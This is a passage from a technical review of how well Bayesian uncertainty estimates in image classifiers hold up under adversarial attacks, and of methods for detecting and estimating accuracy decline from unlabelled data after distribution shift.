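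The same paper points out that mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy. If an attack raises the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.99 in a two-class problem, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. Predictive variance has a similar ceiling of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is about 0.01 in this example. An attack that succeeds in producing a confident wrong answer therefore also lowers the epistemic uncertainty, even if it wasn't designed to.

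### A proof about an idealised network

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a sufficiently good Bayesian network can't make confident mistakes on inputs altered to deceive it. They count an input as adversarial only if the network classifies it with high probability, so a wrong answer with a probability near 0.5 doesn't count. This definition suits a review queue, because a person would see that case.

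Take two classes, and call a prediction confident if the probability of "cat" is above 0.9 or below 0.1. The proof has two conditions:

- The network gives every training image its correct label with a probability of 1, and its output ignores every transformation that leaves the right label unchanged. If a cat moved sideways is still a cat, the output must stay the same.
- The mutual information is above 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, everywhere except in small balls around the training images and their transformed versions.

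The network's output is continuous, so close enough to a training image the probability stays within 0.1 of its value there. Inside such a ball, every answer is confident and agrees with the training label. Outside the balls,

$$H(\bar p) \;\ge\; I \;>\; H(0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

An entropy above 0.47 bits means the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the network is not confident. Every possible input is either inside a ball or outside all of them, so the network cannot make a confident error.

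The condition about transformations rules out a trivial solution, in which a network accepts its own training images and rejects everything else. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with two classes of points on two spheres, one inside the other. A network that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others. For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that matter, and Gal and Smith take good test accuracy as a sign that a network has learned enough of them.

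Gal and Smith's result depends mostly on the condition on mutual information. This condition requires uncertainty to be high everywhere away from the data, which is already what a detector needs. Gal and Smith say that they haven't proved that such a network exists, and that some choices of prior would make the uncertainty rise too slowly or not at all. Later work by D'Angelo and Henning gives a reason to expect that ReLU networks can fail to meet the condition.

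To see how close a real network comes, they used HMC to fit a small one to artificial images of three digits. A strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed the predicted label of 32% of the images, while random noise of the same size changed 23%. For an ordinary network, the figures were 97% and 3%. The ordinary network's predictions on attacked images were also nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the HMC network.

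Monte Carlo dropout did worse than HMC. It had "holes" far from the data, where its uncertainty dropped to zero but HMC's did not. In these holes, Gal and Smith found meaningless images that the dropout network classified with high confidence.

Carbone and colleagues (2020) gave a different theoretical reason for optimism. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each pixel. In the limit of infinite data, the gradients of the sampled networks cancel out on average, so the attack has no direction to follow. In their experiments, HMC networks stayed 97% accurate on MNIST under PGD, which seemed to confirm the theory.

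### What happened when others checked the code

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) checked the published code behind several of these claims and found errors that had made the attacks too weak or the detectors look better than they were.

In the code used by Carbone and colleagues, the networks already output probabilities, but the attack applied the softmax to them a second time. This turns a confident 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, which blurs the information the attack needs. The code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of computing the gradient for their averaged prediction. On top of that, the raw scores were so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero, for purely numerical reasons. Correcting these problems changed the results on MNIST completely:

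| Network | Accuracy on clean images | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

For both networks, the reported accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, although FGSM is normally the weaker attack. This is a warning sign similar to the one in the PGD results of Ahmed and colleagues.

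Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment also had the double softmax, along with two other errors. The pixel values of the noisy images in their comparison ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped every value to between 0 and 1. This removed most of the detail and made the noisy images nearly identical, so the network was very certain about them. The code also left on a setting meant only for training, which let the network use statistics shared by a whole group of images. Those statistics could help it tell the groups apart. After Feng and colleagues fixed all three errors, withholding the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy on the rest, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

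Feng and colleagues accept the analysis by Carbone and colleagues for infinite data, but they don't think it explains how real networks behave with finite data. Their results don't contradict the idealised-network proof either, since the results imply only that the tested networks don't meet its conditions.

They then ran their own tests, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can sample from its posterior. Under PGD, Bayesian networks were about as inaccurate as ordinary ones. On MNIST, for example, HMC was right 0.6% of the time and an ordinary network 1.1%. Smaller changes to the images did not significantly change the comparison.

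This seems to conflict with the resistance that Gal and Smith saw in their HMC network. The results may differ because Gal and Smith's attack used a single newly sampled network at each step, whereas Feng and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction. The two studies also used different data and changed the inputs by different amounts.

To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and withheld the most uncertain ones first. They measured average selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over withholding rates from 0 to 99%. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, because it removes all the attacked images first and accuracy rises from 50% to 100% by the time half the images are gone. A detector that removes all the clean images first scores 12.5%, and random withholding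 scores 50%.

| Data and method | Plain noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD, then lowering the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 100% | 87% | 63% | 60% |
| MNIST, dropout | 100% | 83% | 25% | 27% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 100% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99% | 77% | 23% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, variational inference | 99% | 82% | 20% | 20% |

The scores for noise can exceed 87.5% because the networks still classified the noisy images correctly, so there was little to detect. FGSM also left some classifications correct, which raises its scores. But a score of 20% under PGD is far below chance. On CIFAR-10, a review queue based on these uncertainties would have sent reviewers mostly unaltered images and let the attacked ones through.

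PGD lowered the uncertainty even though it was designed only to change the label, as Smith and Gal's upper bound on mutual information would suggest. On CIFAR-10, adding a second stage to lower the uncertainty further made little difference.

HMC on MNIST is a partial exception. It scored 63% and 60%, which is above chance, so the uncertainty from the closest approximation to the posterior still gave some warning. But it scored only 48% and 41% on pictures of clothing. The network had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows whether HMC would do better with a larger one, because sampling it requires a supercomputer.

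### Why more steps can lower the uncertainty

Consider a two-class problem in which the sampled networks disagree by a fixed amount. Their logits for the correct class have a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts only the mean:

| Mean logit for the correct class | Typical answer | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (original image) | Right, confident | about 0.001 |
| 0 | Undecided | about 0.043 |
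| −4 | Wrong, confident | about 0.001 |
| −8 | Wrong, very confident | about 0.0000005 |

Variance rises to a peak at the boundary between the classes and falls again on the far side. At −4 the wrong answer has the same variance as the original right one, and at −8 its variance is much lower. A threshold on variance therefore catches an attack only if the altered input ends up near the boundary.

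The CIFAR-10 results of Feinman and colleagues show this pattern. When the attack stopped at the first mistake, uncertainty rose for 83% of the images, but when the attack continued past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4%. The size of the change can't fully explain this difference, because FGSM made larger changes and still raised the uncertainty for three quarters of the images. FGSM takes a single large step in a direction set by the slope at the original image. Because the slope changes along the way, the step often ends between classes. An attack that corrects its direction after every small step can keep moving deeper into the wrong class.

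Observations of an attack in progress support this account. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues describe a first stage in which variance grows until the label flips, and a second in which it shrinks as the wrong class comes to dominate the prediction. A single large enough step can sometimes reach the second stage too, which would fit the fall in variance that Ahmed and colleagues recorded as FGSM grew stronger.

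Tests with random noise provide little evidence about how the uncertainty behaves under attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a random change of a given length typically has only about one fifty-fifth of that length in any particular direction, so almost none of the noise moves the image toward the boundary with a wrong class. These tests measure how the uncertainty behaves on typical changes, but an attacker can search for exceptions and needs only one.

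### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

If a system uses uncertainty to decide which cases people review, an attacker may want to change the uncertainty directly. The attacker could lower it on wrong answers to hide them from reviewers, or raise it on right answers to fill the review queue with correctly classified cases.

The second kind of attack can let errors through without altering any of the misclassified inputs. In the earlier workload example, a flag sent 260 of 1,000 cases to review, including 80 of the 100 errors. If an attacker raises the uncertainty on 200 cases that the system would have decided correctly without review, the queue grows to 460. If the reviewers still have time for only 260 and pick them at random, they see about 45 errors instead of 80.

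*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration that a Gaussian process classifier's confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when it misclassifies an altered input. Such classifiers have smooth uncertainty, which makes them easier to study than neural networks.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe an attack on ImageNet classifiers that makes the network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The attack never changes the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same and checking it would not reveal the attack. The changes to the image can also be smaller than in an ordinary attack, because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary.

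In their main tests, the attacker couldn't see inside the target and could only ask it for labels, using other networks as stand-ins. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better:

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | One ResNet-50 | Ensemble of five, similar stand-ins | Ensemble of five, different stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
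| 0.0005 | 0.142 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.005 | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.182 |
| 0.05 | 0.457 | 0.381 | 0.291 |

A change of 0.005 is little more than one brightness level out of 255. The single network was wrong on 24% of the images, so ranking them at random would give an AURC of about 0.24. The network's AURC was 0.437, which means that ranking the images by its confidence was worse than ranking them at random. When the attacker had full access to another network, almost all of the 20% of answers in which that network was most confident were wrong.

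This attack's main weakness is that it needs each image's correct label to determine whether to raise or lower the classifier's confidence. An attacker without the labels might get them from another accurate model. An attacker who only wanted a lender to approve more bad loans wouldn't need the labels, and could raise the classifier's confidence in every approval.

Monte Carlo dropout was slightly more resistant to altered inputs than plain softmax, and the number of runs per image made no difference. Ensembles were more resistant than single networks, and larger ensembles were more resistant than smaller ones.

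Ledda and colleagues concluded the opposite about ensembles. They assumed an attacker with full access who wants only to lower the uncertainty, whether the answer is right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, their attacks cut the variance of an ensemble of five to about a millionth, compared with about a ten-thousandth for dropout, and they called ensembles the least robust method they tested.

The two studies measured different things. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well uncertainty ranked the images, and their attack raised uncertainty on correct answers and lowered it on wrong ones. Very low variance on every image need not harm such a ranking, which depends only on how the images' variances compare. The datasets also differed, so we can't tell from either result how well an ensemble would perform in a particular review queue.

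Ledda and colleagues tested the ranking on a mixture of familiar CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images, attacking only the unfamiliar ones. Once the permitted change was large enough, the methods withheld familiar images first. Feng and colleagues saw the same reversal when they lowered the uncertainty on photographs of house numbers shown to CIFAR-10 networks. Average selective accuracy fell from about 80% to 15%, close to the worst possible score.

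Ledda and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Uncertainty along the edges of objects was hard to remove, because the label has to change there. An attack that pushed the whole image towards a single label, usually "background", removed the uncertainty everywhere. A specialist who relied on a map of uncertainty to find doubtful areas would then see none marked.

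*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes the most general attacks so far, which can push a Bayesian model's whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses. Arce and colleagues tested them on a small network trained on MNIST with variational inference, using images of letters as unfamiliar inputs. Before the attack, the network had low entropy on digits and higher entropy on letters. Small changes to the digit images raised their entropy until it no longer helped to separate digits from letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, though a stronger attack nearly erased the difference that way too. If this holds more widely, an attacker can more easily overload human reviewers with needless warnings than hide the classifier's errors from them.

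In most of these experiments, the attacker knows everything about the model, which is rarely the case outside a laboratory. Arce and colleagues tested attackers who knew less, using wine ratings. The attack aimed to inflate a Bayesian network's estimate of a wine's value. An attacker who had the training data but not the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything. With only a third of the data, the attack was weaker but still worked. Keeping a model's design secret may therefore offer limited protection.

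### Defences

Alongside dropout variance, Feinman and colleagues proposed a second signal, which measures how densely the internal features of the predicted class's training images surround those of the input image. Under the attack that continued past the first mistake, variance rose for only 4% of CIFAR-10 images, but density fell for 99%. A detector that combined both signals reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on house numbers. However, they trained it on examples of the same attacks, so these scores don't show how well it would detect a new attack.

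Attackers can also adapt to a defence. A detector that set a threshold on dropout variance caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms. Ledda and colleagues recount that, within months, Carlini and Wagner adapted an attack to get past it 98% of the time. The adapted attack had to change the images considerably more, so the detector still made the attacker's job harder.

Combining several dropout networks removes some of the regions where a single network is wrongly confident. On images of cats and dogs, Gal and Smith found that an ensemble of five separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for a single network. They didn't test the ensemble against an attack on the uncertainty itself.

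The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Feng and colleagues write that, after nearly a decade of research, only adversarial training has produced results that survive repeated attempts to break them at the usual attack strengths. Some other methods offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for much smaller changes to the image.

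Several groups have combined adversarial training with Bayesian networks. A 2018 version lost much of its apparent robustness when another researcher attacked it properly. The evaluation code for a 2021 method with guarantees used the same double softmax and averaged gradients that had misled Carbone and colleagues. In 2022, Doan and colleagues observed that the usual combination can make the sampled networks nearly identical, which weakens any warning based on disagreement between them. They proposed a training objective to keep the networks diverse.

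Feng and colleagues object that these methods change the objective so much that the result no longer approximates a true posterior. For a review queue, this matters little if the uncertainty still ranks errors well. Their more serious objection is that these studies measured only whether the label survived an attack, not whether the uncertainty did. Galil and El-Yaniv tried their attack on an adversarially trained network, though not a Bayesian one, and found that the training gave no significant protection.

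A detector may also be no easier to build than a robust classifier. Feng and colleagues cite Tramèr's (2022) proof that one could turn a strong enough detector into a robust classifier, though doing so would take an impractical amount of computation. Claims to have solved detection therefore deserve as much suspicion as claims to have solved robust classification.

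## Detecting a fall in accuracy from a stream of unlabelled cases

Operators also want to know whether the classifier as a whole has become less accurate. Without labels, they may take a rising average variance or a longer review queue as a sign that it has. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) uses uncertainty as a proxy for lost performance and trains a second model to predict the first model's uncertainty, which helps explain the decline.

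### What pooling adds

Suppose a classifier normally flags 5% of its cases for review. In a batch of 400, that is 20 cases on average, and the standard error of the rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 400}$, or about 1.1 percentage points. A batch with 36 flags has a rate of 9%, which is about 3.7 standard errors above normal. Fewer than one normal batch in a thousand would have that many flags. Two flags in a batch of 20 would mean little, because about a quarter of normal batches that size have at least two.

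This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the batch consists of ten nearly identical images from each of 40 patients, the standard error is closer to 3.4 points, and a rate of 9% is not unusual. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An operator who tests one batch a day, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 36 false alarms a year even if the classifier's accuracy never falls.

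Larger batches make harmless changes easier to detect too. In 40,000 cases, a review rate of 5.5% is 4.6 standard errors above a normal rate of 5%, even if accuracy hasn't changed. Accuracy can also collapse while the review rate barely changes, as happened under one of the attacks on medical images.

### Using disagreement to find harmful shifts

Nguyen and colleagues want an alarm only for shifts that reduce accuracy. A test that only compares old and new images would also react to harmless changes, such as a new scanner that makes every image slightly darker.

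D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) looks for disagreement among models that all do well on familiar data. If the rule that determines the correct labels is one of these models, the deployed classifier must be right on any new batch where they all agree with it. When some of them disagree with it on many cases, the classifier may be wrong, but the inputs alone don't show which model is right.

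Searching through every such model would take far too long for a large network, so D3M samples from an approximate posterior instead:

1. The developers train a network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer gives a Gaussian distribution over the raw scores. Averaging the softmax over that distribution gives the main prediction.
2. They take a batch of familiar cases that they kept out of training. For each case, they draw raw scores from its Gaussian, apply the softmax, and pick a label at random according to the resulting probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of cases where this label differs from the main prediction. They repeat the draw 5,000 times and keep the largest disagreement rate.
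3. They do the same for 1,000 batches of familiar cases, which shows how large the maximum normally gets.
4. After deployment, the monitor calculates the maximum for each new batch of the same size. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above a high quantile of the 1,000 stored values, usually the 90th percentile.

In symbols, if $\bar y_i$ is the main prediction for case $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the label from draw $k$, the monitor calculates

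$$\tilde\phi = \max_{k}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\}$$

for a batch of $m$ cases. None of the steps after training uses a label. The monitor also doesn't need the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

The formulas imply that this disagreement is close to a measure of low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues draw the scores for each case separately. With the settings they used in most experiments, the chance that a sampled label differs from the main prediction is exactly one minus the classifier's averaged confidence. In a batch of 100 cases with a confidence of 0.9 each, a typical draw disagrees with the main prediction on 10 cases, and the highest count among 5,000 draws is about 22. If the confidence is 0.8, the highest count is about 35. An attack that produces confident errors would lower the disagreement rate, so D3M would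 probably miss it.

### How often D3M detected a decline

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, yet many classifiers do slightly worse on it. The third shift was the change of hospital in Camelyon17. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm:

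| Cases per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In batches of 50 cases from three datasets, a test based on the entropy of a deep ensemble detected 64%, 68% and 82% of the shifted batches. Detectron, an earlier method that retrains networks to disagree on each new batch, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data. Another method, which trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, detected 98% of the heart disease batches but only 4% of those from CIFAR-10.1, whose photographs look almost the same as the old ones.

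D3M's figures come only from runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, because Nguyen and colleagues discarded the others. An operator could run the same check before deployment. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how often it detected the harmful shift, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The results also varied a lot between runs. On heart disease data with 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital could easily end up with a much worse monitor than the average suggests.

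These three datasets can't show whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used their 14-day mortality model and the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained the model on older records and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M's false alarm rate, which had a target of 5%, stayed low. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell sharply, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. This was an easy test, since fewer than 1% of the younger group died, compared with almost 8% of the older one.

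The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule connecting inputs to labels hasn't changed, but even when that is true, D3M can miss a fall in accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier and an equally accurate model each get a different 5% of familiar cases wrong, so they disagree on 10%. On new data, the classifier's error rate rises to 8%, but no model as accurate on familiar cases disagrees with it on more than 9%, so the largest disagreement has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such situations the detection rate is only on the order of the false alarm rate, whatever the batch size. This is less likely with a more accurate classifier, because models that are right on nearly all familiar cases can disagree on only a few of them.

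### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An alarm doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen. The simplest way to estimate accuracy on a batch is to average the classifier's confidence over its cases, so an average of 0.91 gives an estimated accuracy of 91%. This estimate is too high when the classifier is overconfident, as classifiers often are after a shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar cases. The developers find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 75% of a new batch exceeds 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The estimate is accurate as long as the share of cases above the threshold equals the share classified correctly, even if they aren't the same cases.

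On natural variations of ImageNet, this estimate missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When the new images showed subtypes absent from training, its average error rose to 11.4 points on a dataset of living things and 18.3 on one of objects, though the other methods did even worse.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, also combines several confidence scores. Across three image classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

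An estimate that is off by an average of 3 points is too imprecise to confirm a fall from 95% to 92%, although it would show a fall to 80%. Estimates for individual classes were much less accurate. MOVAL's estimate of sensitivity, the share of each class that the classifier finds, was off by an average of 15.8 points. Sensitivity may matter more to a clinic than overall accuracy, which can stay high while the classifier misses most cases of a rare disease.

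### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Accuracy can also be estimated from how often the members of a deep ensemble agree. In the simplest version, if two networks give the same label to 85% of a batch, their estimated accuracy is 85%. This estimate fails when the networks make the same mistakes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more reliable way to use agreement. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar data and on new data, and plotted one against the other. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, after a rescaling with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When they plotted accuracy in the same way, it followed almost the same line:

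$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

Developers can therefore find $a$ and $b$ from agreement, without labels for the new data. For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, agreement gave a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clean photographs would have an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

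The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of four kinds of estimate. The last column shows how well a straight line fits the agreement data, where 1 is a perfect fit. The "agreement line" is a refined version of the calculation above.

| New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Simple agreement | Agreement line | Fit of the line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.997 |
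| CIFAR-10 in fog | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 2.9 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 0.23 |

The agreement line was about as accurate as thresholded confidence on the first three datasets and much more accurate on the last two. Its main advantage is that an operator can check the fit without labels. The poor fits for the wildlife cameras and Camelyon17 would have given an operator reason to distrust the estimates. However, the method needs several networks, and Baek and colleagues mostly used collections of 150 or more. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run also worked, with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1.

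A decline in accuracy seems harder to measure than to detect. D3M detected the change to a new hospital in Camelyon17 from as few as ten images in most trials, but none of these methods could estimate accuracy there to within 5 points on average.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, nobody can determine accuracy from unlabelled data, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs. This is because two situations can have the same inputs but different correct labels. Any method that uses only the inputs gives the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong for at least one.

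The problem arises even with ordinary shifts. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. A certain sign shows up on the scans of 180 of the ill patients and 80 of the healthy ones. A classifier that calls everyone with the sign ill is right about 900 patients, or 90%. Later, the sign appears in 500 of 1,000 new patients. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | The disease has become more common | The sign has become more common |
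|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often ill and healthy patients have the sign | How often patients with and without the sign are ill |
| Patients who are ill | 500 | about 360 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | about 83% |

The scans are identical in both cases, but the shift is harmful in only one. Collecting more scans wouldn't show which case is true, so an operator would need outside information, such as news of an outbreak.

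Importance weighting, a common method, would estimate the accuracy at 83%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes the method as reweighting old labelled cases so that their distribution of inputs matches that of the new cases, then calculating accuracy on the weighted cases. Here, patients with the sign would count for more. The estimate is right only if the relationship between the sign and the label hasn't changed.

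The other methods also make assumptions. Thresholded confidence requires the share of cases above the threshold to keep matching accuracy, and the agreement line requires agreement and accuracy to change together. These assumptions held well enough on many of the datasets researchers tried, but they may not hold at a particular hospital next year.

### When the correct label changes

Suppose doctors adopt a new definition of a disease that changes the correct label for 15% of cases, while the patients and their scans stay the same. A two-class classifier was 95% accurate before the change. If its right and wrong answers are relabelled at the same rate, its new accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.15$, or 81.5%.

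The inputs and the weights haven't changed, so every monitoring score stays the same. The review rate remains at 5%, and thresholded confidence still gives an accuracy estimate of 95%. Other networks trained on the old labels agree as often as before, so the agreement line still fits perfectly. D3M raises an alarm on about 10% of batches, its false alarm rate. Neither a larger batch nor a perfect posterior would help, because the training data contain no information about the new definition.

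### What a few labels add

A random sample of 100 labelled cases would reveal the new definition. An operator would find about 18 errors, when 95% accuracy would produce about 5, give or take 2. Detecting a smaller decline requires more labels. A fall from 95% to 92% is 1.4 standard errors in a sample of 100, but 2.8 in a sample of 400.

Unlabelled cases can make a small labelled sample more informative. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses another model, or the classifier itself, to give the unlabelled cases provisional labels, then uses the true labels to correct the estimated error rate. For example, suppose the provisional labels imply an error rate of 10% on a large unlabelled batch and 8% on the labelled cases, where the true labels show 14%. The provisional labels understate the error rate on the labelled cases by 6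 points, so the corrected estimate for the batch is 16%. This estimate is right on average even if the provisional labels are poor, but poor labels make it less precise.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the test. So the unlabelled images shortened the delay by about a fifth, but detection depended mainly on the labels.

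The method guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen limit, which the researchers set at 25%, and it assumes nothing about the kind of shift. However, it can be slow to detect a sudden fall in accuracy because it averages errors over the whole period since deployment. If the error rate were 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumped to 25%, the average would take another 333 steps to reach 10%.

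Labels can also show when a confidence-based estimate has stopped working. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample after a severe shift to check MOVAL and, if necessary, recalibrate it. Operators may need some of the same labels to check whether a repair has worked. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) studies how to share a limited number of labels between such tasks.

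A review queue already produces labels, but they don't come from a random sample. In the earlier workload example, 31% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. The reviewed cases also provide little information about the errors that the threshold missed. Measuring those errors requires labelling a random sample of the cases that the classifier decided without review. In that example, 100 such cases would contain about 3 errors before the shift and 14 after it.
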